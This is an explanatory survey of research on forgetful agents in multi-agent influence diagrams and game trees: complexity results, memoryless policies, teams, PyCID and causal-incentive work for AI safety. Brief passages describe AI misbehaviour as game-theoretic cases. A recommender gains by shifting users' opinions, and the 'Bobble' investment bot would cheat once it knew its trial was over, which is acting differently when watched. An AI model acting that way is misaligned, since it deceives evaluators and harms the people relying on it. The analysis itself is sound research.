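Sufficient recall, with the added check for shared rules, excludes both of Bob's games. The algorithm therefore covers only games that already have a Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies, not those in which forgetting prevents one from existing.

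Ordinary correlated equilibria are harder to compute because an agent can have exponentially many pure policies. If a game is given as a payoff matrix, linear programming can find an equilibrium using one inequality for each pair of policies. For a game tree, this linear program can be exponentially large. Farina and Pipis (2024), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games*, explain that the standard algorithm for more compact descriptions does not apply directly to game trees either. A polynomial-time method exists for any fixed margin of error, but its running time may grow exponentially as the margin shrinks.

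In 2023, Fox and colleagues called the complexity of finding an exact correlated equilibrium in a game tree or a MAID unknown. Cheval, Horn and colleagues partly answered the question for trees in November 2026. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* proves that, for trees with perfect recall, the problem belongs to PPAD, a class of search problems in which a fixed-point argument guarantees a solution. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a payoff matrix is among the hardest problems in this class, so finding a correlated equilibrium of such a tree is no harder.

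Their algorithm starts from an approximate Nash equilibrium and rewrites each agent's policy as a mixture of a few pure ones. It then selects a small set of policy profiles that preserves what each agent would gain by disobeying, and solves a linear program to find exact probabilities for those profiles. For a tree with $N$ leaves, the result uses at most $1+N(N-1)$ profiles. With two players, finding an equilibrium within a similar limit on the number of profiles is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in PPAD. It is not known whether the problem stays that hard without the limit.

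Two other papers from 2026 suggest that the problem is hard, but neither settles the question for trees. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, prove that computing even an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete in polytope games, a broader class in which each player chooses a point in a many-sided convex region. In *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026), the same group obtains hardness results for games that move between states over time.

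Finding a good correlated equilibrium is harder than finding any at all. In *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (July 2025) studied how hard it is to decide whether a tree with perfect recall has an equilibrium whose total payoff exceeds a threshold. For ordinary correlated equilibria, this problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory. For staged ones, it is NP-complete, where NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly given a suitable hint.

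The proof for ordinary equilibria uses chance moves, and its authors have withdrawn an earlier claim that it also covered trees without chance moves. Horn has since shown that the problem with chance moves is EXPTIME-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time.

None of this settles the question for agents that forget. The PPAD proof requires that an approximate Nash equilibrium exist in behavioural policies, and forgetful Bob's game has none when the permitted error is small. The result also does not carry over to diagrams, even with perfect recall, because a tree can be exponentially larger than the diagram it represents.

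### Nash equilibria in diagrams

Finding a mixed Nash equilibrium of a MAID is PPAD-hard because any payoff matrix can be written as a diagram with one decision per agent. For behavioural policies, Fox and colleagues study three yes-or-no questions. Their results need a few more complexity classes:

- PP contains questions about whether a probability exceeds a threshold, such as whether more than half of all possible inputs satisfy a formula.
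- $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$ is like NP, except that checking the hint may require answers to PP questions.
- coNP and $\mathrm{coNP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$ are the mirror images of NP and $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$, where the hint proves a "no" answer.
- NEXPTIME allows both the hint and the time to check it to be exponential.

| Problem | In general | With bounded treewidth | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
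| Can an agent earn more than $q$ against fixed opponents? | $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete | NP-complete | PP-complete if the agent has few decisions and few observations at each |
| Is a given profile a Nash equilibrium? | $\mathrm{coNP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-hard without chance variables |
| Does a behavioural equilibrium exist? | NEXPTIME-hard | no separate result | NEXPTIME-complete without chance variables |
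| Find a pure equilibrium under sufficient information | no separate result | no separate result | polynomial if decisions have few observations and the first problem is solvable in polynomial time |

The problem in the first row is hard because the agent must search through its policies and calculate the expected utility of each. Bounded treewidth makes the calculation easy, and having few decisions with few observations makes the search easy. Either restriction alone leaves the other difficulty, but under both, the problem is solvable in polynomial time.

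The hardness proof encodes a logic problem called E-MAJSAT as a MAID. A formula's true-or-false variables are split into two groups, and the problem is to decide whether some setting of the first group makes the formula true for more than half of the settings of the second. In the MAID, each variable in the first group is a decision with no observations, and each variable in the second is a fair coin toss. Further variables compute the formula step by step, and the agent earns 1 if the formula is true.

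In the formula $(x\lor y)\land(\lnot x\lor y\lor z)$, the agent chooses $x$ and coin flips determine $y$ and $z$. If $x$ is true, the formula holds unless $y$ and $z$ are both false, so the agent's expected utility is $\tfrac34$. If $x$ is false, the formula holds only when $y$ is true, so the expected utility is $\tfrac12$. The agent can get more than $\tfrac12$, so the answer to the logic problem is yes. A fast method for the first row of the table would also solve every problem of this kind quickly.

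A method that answers only yes or no can also find a best policy if each decision has few observations. One varies $q$ to find the highest achievable payoff, then fixes the decision rules one at a time, choosing each so that this payoff remains achievable. Under sufficient information, one can do this for each decision in turn, working backwards, which gives the polynomial case in the last row.

Fox and colleagues also state that checking an equilibrium stays $\mathrm{coNP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-hard under sufficient information. This is doubtful, because one could optimise each agent's decisions one by one and compare the result with that agent's expected utility under the given profile. This takes only polynomially many probability calculations, and complexity theorists do not expect a $\mathrm{coNP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-hard problem to be that easy. The logic encoding does not support the claim either,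 because its decisions generally depend on one another in a loop.

### Two limits of the results

The best-response problem is to decide whether some *pure* policy earns more than $q$. Considering only pure policies doesn't change the answer for an agent that is merely forgetful, but it gives the wrong answer for the absent-minded driver when $1 \le q < \tfrac43$.

The same gap affects the second row of the table. The proof rejects a profile as an equilibrium only if some agent has a better pure policy. No pure policy is better than the driver's policy of always continuing, yet that policy is not an equilibrium in behavioural policies. The proof therefore works only for agents that are not absent-minded.

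Finding the true optimum for an absent-minded agent means maximising a polynomial. For the driver, the decision problem is whether some $p$ between 0 and 1 satisfies $1+2p-3p^2\ge t$, where $t$ is a target payoff. *Imperfect-Recall Games* reports that for game trees in general, deciding whether a single agent can reach an exact target is $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete. The class $\exists\mathbb{R}$ contains the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes NP and is probably larger. If a small error in the payoff is allowed, the problem is NP-complete.

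The other limit is that the NEXPTIME result appears to need decisions with many observed variables, but elsewhere in the paper Fox and colleagues assume that variables have few parents, so that the probability tables stay small. Neither the paper nor the thesis addresses this conflict, which can be seen by counting the probabilities in a policy.

A decision with $k$ binary observations has $2^k$ decision contexts, so 100 yes-or-no decisions with three such observations each need only 800 probabilities in total. An equilibrium is a choice of these 800 numbers such that no agent gains by changing its own. Each agent's expected utility is a polynomial in these numbers, so known algorithms can decide in exponential time whether an equilibrium exists. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives such an algorithm for approximate equilibria. When each decision has few observations, the algorithm's running time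 is exponential in a polynomial of the diagram's size, even though the tree may be exponentially large. The problem is then in EXPTIME, so it could be NEXPTIME-hard only if EXPTIME and NEXPTIME were the same class, which most theorists doubt.

If decisions can observe many variables, $k$ grows with the diagram, and writing down a policy can take exponential space. The hardness proof starts from partial order games, where this can happen. The proof sketch gives the number of policy profiles without chance variables as only about $2^{|V|}$, where $|V|$ is the number of variables, but that figure must be the length of a profile. If it were the number of profiles, one could try them all in exponential time, and the problem would again be in EXPTIME.

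### The same questions for game trees

*Imperfect-Recall Games* measures difficulty against the size of the game tree and places the problems in much lower complexity classes. Deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists is $\exists\mathbb{R}$-hard. The approximate version, which is to distinguish games with an exact equilibrium from those without even an approximate one, is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply, and they can be solved with polynomial memory. The hardness proof attaches a penalty shoot-out with no equilibrium to a game whose value is hard to determine. Whether the players can avoid the shoot-out in equilibrium depends on that value.

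These results don't contradict the NEXPTIME result, because a game's tree can be far larger than its diagram. Thirty independent coin tosses take thirty nodes in a diagram but over a billion leaves in a tree, so an algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the tree may be very slow relative to the size of the diagram. Expected utility is also easy to calculate from a tree by summing over the leaves, so the tree results for forgetful agents resemble the bounded-treewidth column of the table. For example, deciding whether a single forgetful agent can reach a target payoff is NP-complete in both.

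Relaxing the equilibrium concept reduces the complexity further. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that approximating a multiselves equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing only its present action, is PPAD-complete.

Polynomial-time algorithms can find an optimal policy for a single agent with A-loss recall, which means that everything the agent has forgotten traces back to its own past actions. It remembers making an earlier decision but not what it chose. Gimbert and colleagues extend this result to games that have A-loss recall after the moves are reordered. In their example, a die is rolled and two teammates each choose a side of a coin. Alice knows roughly what the die showed, and Bob knows nothing. Treated as a single agent, the team forgets what Alice knew about the roll before Bob moves. If Bob moves first, the team forgets only his choice, and the payoffs are unchanged because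 neither teammate sees the other's move.

One can test in polynomial time whether such a reordering exists. Gimbert and colleagues also show that any game without absent-mindedness has an equivalent with A-loss recall, but the equivalent may be exponentially larger. Forgetful Bob already has A-loss recall, so finding his best reply to a known policy of Alice's is easy. Against an opponent who adapts, however, deciding what an agent with A-loss recall can guarantee itself is NP-hard, even if the opponent has perfect recall.

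## Why would an AI agent forget, and what has this model given to AI safety research?

*Imperfect-Recall Games* gives several reasons why designers build AI systems that forget, even though a computer can keep a record of everything it has seen. It also points out that forgetting by design follows fixed rules, which makes it easier to model than human forgetting.

One reason is privacy. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the example in 2019 of a driving assistant that intervenes when the human driver makes a serious mistake. It has to judge how skilled the driver is, but it is not allowed to store information about them.

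A system can also forget when developers run several copies of one agent in the same environment, because one copy may not know what another has just learned. If the copies run the same program and cannot tell which copy they are, the agent as a whole is absent-minded. Teams whose members cannot communicate freely have much the same problem. An agent tested in simulation may also later act in the real world without knowing what it did in the test.

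Poker programs forget in order to save computing power. The full game is too large to solve, so they solve a smaller version that treats similar situations as identical. Suppose a program can distinguish 10,000 situations in the last round of betting. If it remembers which of 100 categories its earlier hand belonged to, it can sort its present hand into only 100 categories. If it forgets the earlier category, it can use all 10,000 for the present hand. The first programs to beat the best humans at no-limit Texas hold'em relied on this kind of simplification.

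### One policy for every time step

Fox and colleagues apply their model to Markov games, in which agents move between states. At each time step $t$, every agent $i$ sees the state $S_t$, chooses an action $A^i_t$ and receives a payoff $R^i_t$. The state and the actions determine the probabilities of the next state, $S_{t+1}$. These probabilities are the same at every step, so a single parameter node in the mechanised graph sets them all.

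Agents in such games often have to learn a memoryless, stationary policy, which fixes the probability of each action in each state regardless of the time or what happened before. One decision-rule node then has arrows to all of the agent's decisions, so the agent counts as absent-minded. Even a system with a working clock is absent-minded in this sense if its policy cannot depend on the time.

A small example shows what such an agent can lose. A robot works for two time steps. Running its motor gently pays 2 and does no damage, while running it at full power pays 4 but burns it out, so that the robot earns nothing afterwards. A robot that can use a clock runs gently first, then at full power, and earns 6. A robot with a memoryless policy has to choose full power with the same probability $p$ whenever the motor works, so it expects

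$$4p+(1-p)\bigl(2+4p+2(1-p)\bigr)=4+2p-2p^2.$$

Its best choice is $p=\tfrac12$, which earns 4.5, while either pure policy earns 4. Like the absent-minded driver, this robot does better by randomising afresh at each decision.

Fox and colleagues also note that a Markov game with no final step may have no Nash equilibrium in memoryless stationary policies. They attribute this to absent-mindedness, arguing that a behavioural equilibrium must exist once agents can use a different rule at each step. This explanation is too broad. Their counterexample comes from work by Luca de Alfaro and Rupak Majumdar on omega-regular games, where winning depends on the whole infinite course of play, for instance on whether an agent ever reaches a goal.

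Some games of that kind have no equilibrium even if the agents remember everything. In a standard example, a fugitive has to run home past a guard who has one snowball. If she runs with a small enough probability at each step, she can make her chance of getting home without being hit as close to 1 as she likes. But she has no best policy, with or without a clock, because no policy guarantees that she gets home safely. If she never runs, the guard waits for ever, and if she might run at some step, he can throw at that step.

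The opposite holds for the discounted games common in reinforcement learning, where each step's payoff counts for a fixed fraction less than the one before. A. M. Fink proved in 1964 that these games always have an equilibrium in memoryless stationary policies if the numbers of agents, states and actions are finite. When the other agents' policies are stationary, an agent in a given state faces the same prospects at every time step, so it loses nothing by ignoring the time. The robot loses by ignoring the time only because its work ends after two steps.

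### Teams as one forgetful player

The paper's other application is to teams whose members share a goal but cannot communicate fully. One can treat such a team as a single player. That player is forgetful if the member who acts doesn't know what a teammate saw or did, and absent-minded if that member doesn't know whether a teammate has already acted.

The team's policy is then mixed if its members draw random numbers together before they separate, behavioural if they draw new ones at every decision, and a behavioural mixture if they do both. When two teammates take forgetful Bob's place, a shared coin toss beforehand raises the expected payoff they can guarantee from $-\tfrac12$ to 0.

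Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, use the same correspondence for game trees. Their examples include bridge, where partners cannot see each other's cards, and poker players who collude. They convert a zero-sum contest between two teams into an equivalent game with perfect recall, which standard methods can solve. If the original tree has $N$ nodes and never offers more than $b$ actions at once, the size of their most compact representation grows at worst like

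$$N\,(b+1)^{k+1}.$$

Here $k$ measures how much information teammates do not share. With two actions, each extra unit of $k$ triples the bound, so the method works best when teammates know nearly the same things.

Carminati and colleagues assume that every player knows how many moves have already been made, which rules out absent-mindedness. Fox and colleagues can represent absent-minded teams but offer no comparable algorithm or experiments.

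### A tool for predicting incentives

Fox and MacDermott belong to the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members use causal models to study AI safety. Much of the group's work uses causal influence diagrams, which resemble MAIDs but have a single agent and arrows that stand for cause and effect. The group aims to use a system's objective and environment to predict what it has an incentive to do. For example, a recommender system rewarded for clicks may gain by changing its users' opinions if this makes them click more. In the diagram, a path runs from the system's decision through the users' opinions to the system's payoff.

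The 2021 paper by Hammond and colleagues was partly an attempt to extend this analysis to several agents. It brought subgames and trembling-hand perfect equilibrium to MAIDs. This equilibrium requires a policy to remain a best reply when the other agents make small mistakes. In 2023, Hammond and colleagues introduced causal games, which added the causation missing from the 2021 paper, and the mechanised graph that the work on forgetting relies on.

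Researchers can use a causal game to predict the effects of interventions from outside the game. Suppose a government forces every worker in the job-market game to go to university. If the firm learns of this before it chooses its hiring policy, it will stop treating a degree as a sign of hard work, but if it has already settled on a policy, it will keep rewarding degrees. The mechanised graph can represent both cases because it separates an agent's decision rule from its decision.

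Fox's thesis extends the recall results to causal games, which is straightforward because a causal game is a MAID whose arrows also have a causal meaning. The results matter there because many causal questions, such as whether a change would raise an agent's payoff in every Nash equilibrium, are about all the equilibria of a game. If forgetful Bob can use only behavioural policies, his game has no equilibrium, so the answer is trivially yes, whether the question is about raising his payoff or lowering it. Proposition 3 gives conditions that prevent this, and shows that allowing mixed policies always prevents it.

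### What the software supports

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) introduced a free Python library for influence diagrams. The user lists the arrows, assigns decisions and payoffs to agents, and supplies the probabilities. The library then draws the diagram and searches for equilibria. According to the package's page (Causal Incentives, *PyCID*), users can also study interventions with it and check single-agent diagrams for several types of incentive.

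Neither that page nor the PyCID appendix in Fox's thesis describes a way to make two decisions share a rule, so PyCID has no documented support for absent-minded agents. As of May 2026, the *Pycid* entry in GitPedia, a directory of software projects, still dated the latest release to September 2023.

A user can model a forgetful agent in PyCID by leaving out an arrow, but the results need careful interpretation. According to Fox's appendix, PyCID finds at least one Nash equilibrium for any number of agents. That claim needs a condition such as sufficient recall, because no behavioural equilibrium exists when Bob is forgetful.

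### Later work on MAIDs

In the Oxford group's next paper, *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024), Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge identified a set of basic interventions that can be combined to build any more complicated intervention. They focused on whether agents learn of an intervention in time to adapt to it, rather than whether agents remember their own past.

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) extends the diagrams to agents that disagree about which game they are playing. In its main example, a human evaluating an AI system can observe its capabilities directly, but the system wrongly believes that the human can learn about them only from its behaviour. Each agent's beliefs have their own diagram, which can include beliefs about the other agent's beliefs. This problem differs from forgetting, because Forgetful Bob knows exactly which game he is playing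 and is missing only the result of his earlier move.

*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) also builds on MAIDs and causal games to study uncertainty, in this case about which variables cause which. Its description of MAIDs comes from Koller and Milch and from the 2023 paper on causal games.

### How much is a memory worth?

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon (2024) study forgetting itself in much more depth, using game trees. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, they measure what an agent would gain from a perfect memory. They split its information sets just enough for it to remember everything it once knew and did, without giving it any new information. The value of recall is the agent's payoff in the new game divided by its payoff in the original one. The absent-minded driver could then earn 4 instead of $\tfrac43$, so the value of recall is 3.

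If a single agent always plays its best policy, only absent-mindedness and chance events can raise this ratio above 1. Without them, some pure policy is optimal, and an agent following it can work out its earlier moves from the policy.

To bound the loss from absent-mindedness, Berker and colleagues give each possible ending $z$ a coefficient $\alpha(z)$. This is the probability of making the right sequence of moves if, wherever the same information set recurs, the agent picks each action as often as the path to $z$ requires. The driver's second exit requires her to continue once and exit once, so its coefficient is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. In a game without chance events or negative payoffs,

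$$\text{value of recall}\ \le\ \frac{\max_z u(z)}{\max_z \alpha(z)\,u(z)}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\alpha(z^*)},$$

where $u(z)$ is the payoff at $z$ and $z^*$ is the best ending. For the driver both bounds are 4, a little above the true value of 3.

Other games reach the bound exactly. Suppose an agent must choose left $n/2$ times and then right $n/2$ times to earn 1, and loses its memory after every move. Its best strategy is to toss a fair coin each time, which succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$. With ten moves, an agent that kept its memory could earn 1,024 times as much on average.

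Chance events matter because an agent can forget what it saw. Suppose chance picks one of $n$ symbols, and the agent earns 1 if it copies the symbol twice. It sees the symbol before the first copy but has forgotten it by the second, so it succeeds with probability $1/n$ instead of 1. With one chance event and no absent-mindedness, the value of recall is at most the number of possible outcomes, which this example reaches. A longer formula covers several chance events, and multiplying the bounds for chance events and absent-mindedness gives a bound for games with both. Calculating the exact value of recall is NP-hard, even for a single agent.

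When several agents interact, a better memory can make everyone worse off. In an example from Berker and colleagues, Alice can try out an investment bot called Bobble before trusting it with her money. If Bobble cheats during the free trial, the game ends and Alice receives a little compensation, but if it cheats later, it keeps everything. If Bobble cannot tell whether the trial is over, it does best to behave honestly throughout, because cheating would probably get it caught in the trial. Alice therefore trusts it, and both gain. With perfect recall, Bobble would behave well in the trial and steal the money afterwards, so Alice, who foresees this, decides not to use it. The designer of an AI system may want it to forget so that others have reason to trust it.

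Berker and colleagues work only with trees, but these results could be carried over to MAIDs, where perfect recall means adding the missing arrows and giving each decision its own rule.

### Who has used the model?

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* won the best paper award at TARK 2023, a conference on rationality and knowledge. The clearest use of its results since then is in Fox's own thesis. Later papers on MAIDs address other problems. *Imperfect-Recall Games* and *The Value of Recall* both survey the reasons for studying forgetful agents in their introductions, but neither introduction cites the paper. On this evidence, its influence outside the group that produced it has been small.

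The wider framework has had more practical use. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues used causal games to define deception and tested ways to reduce it in language models. Their definition does not depend on what an agent forgets. Neither Fox and colleagues nor the later papers on MAIDs apply the model of forgetting to a deployed AI system or a language model.
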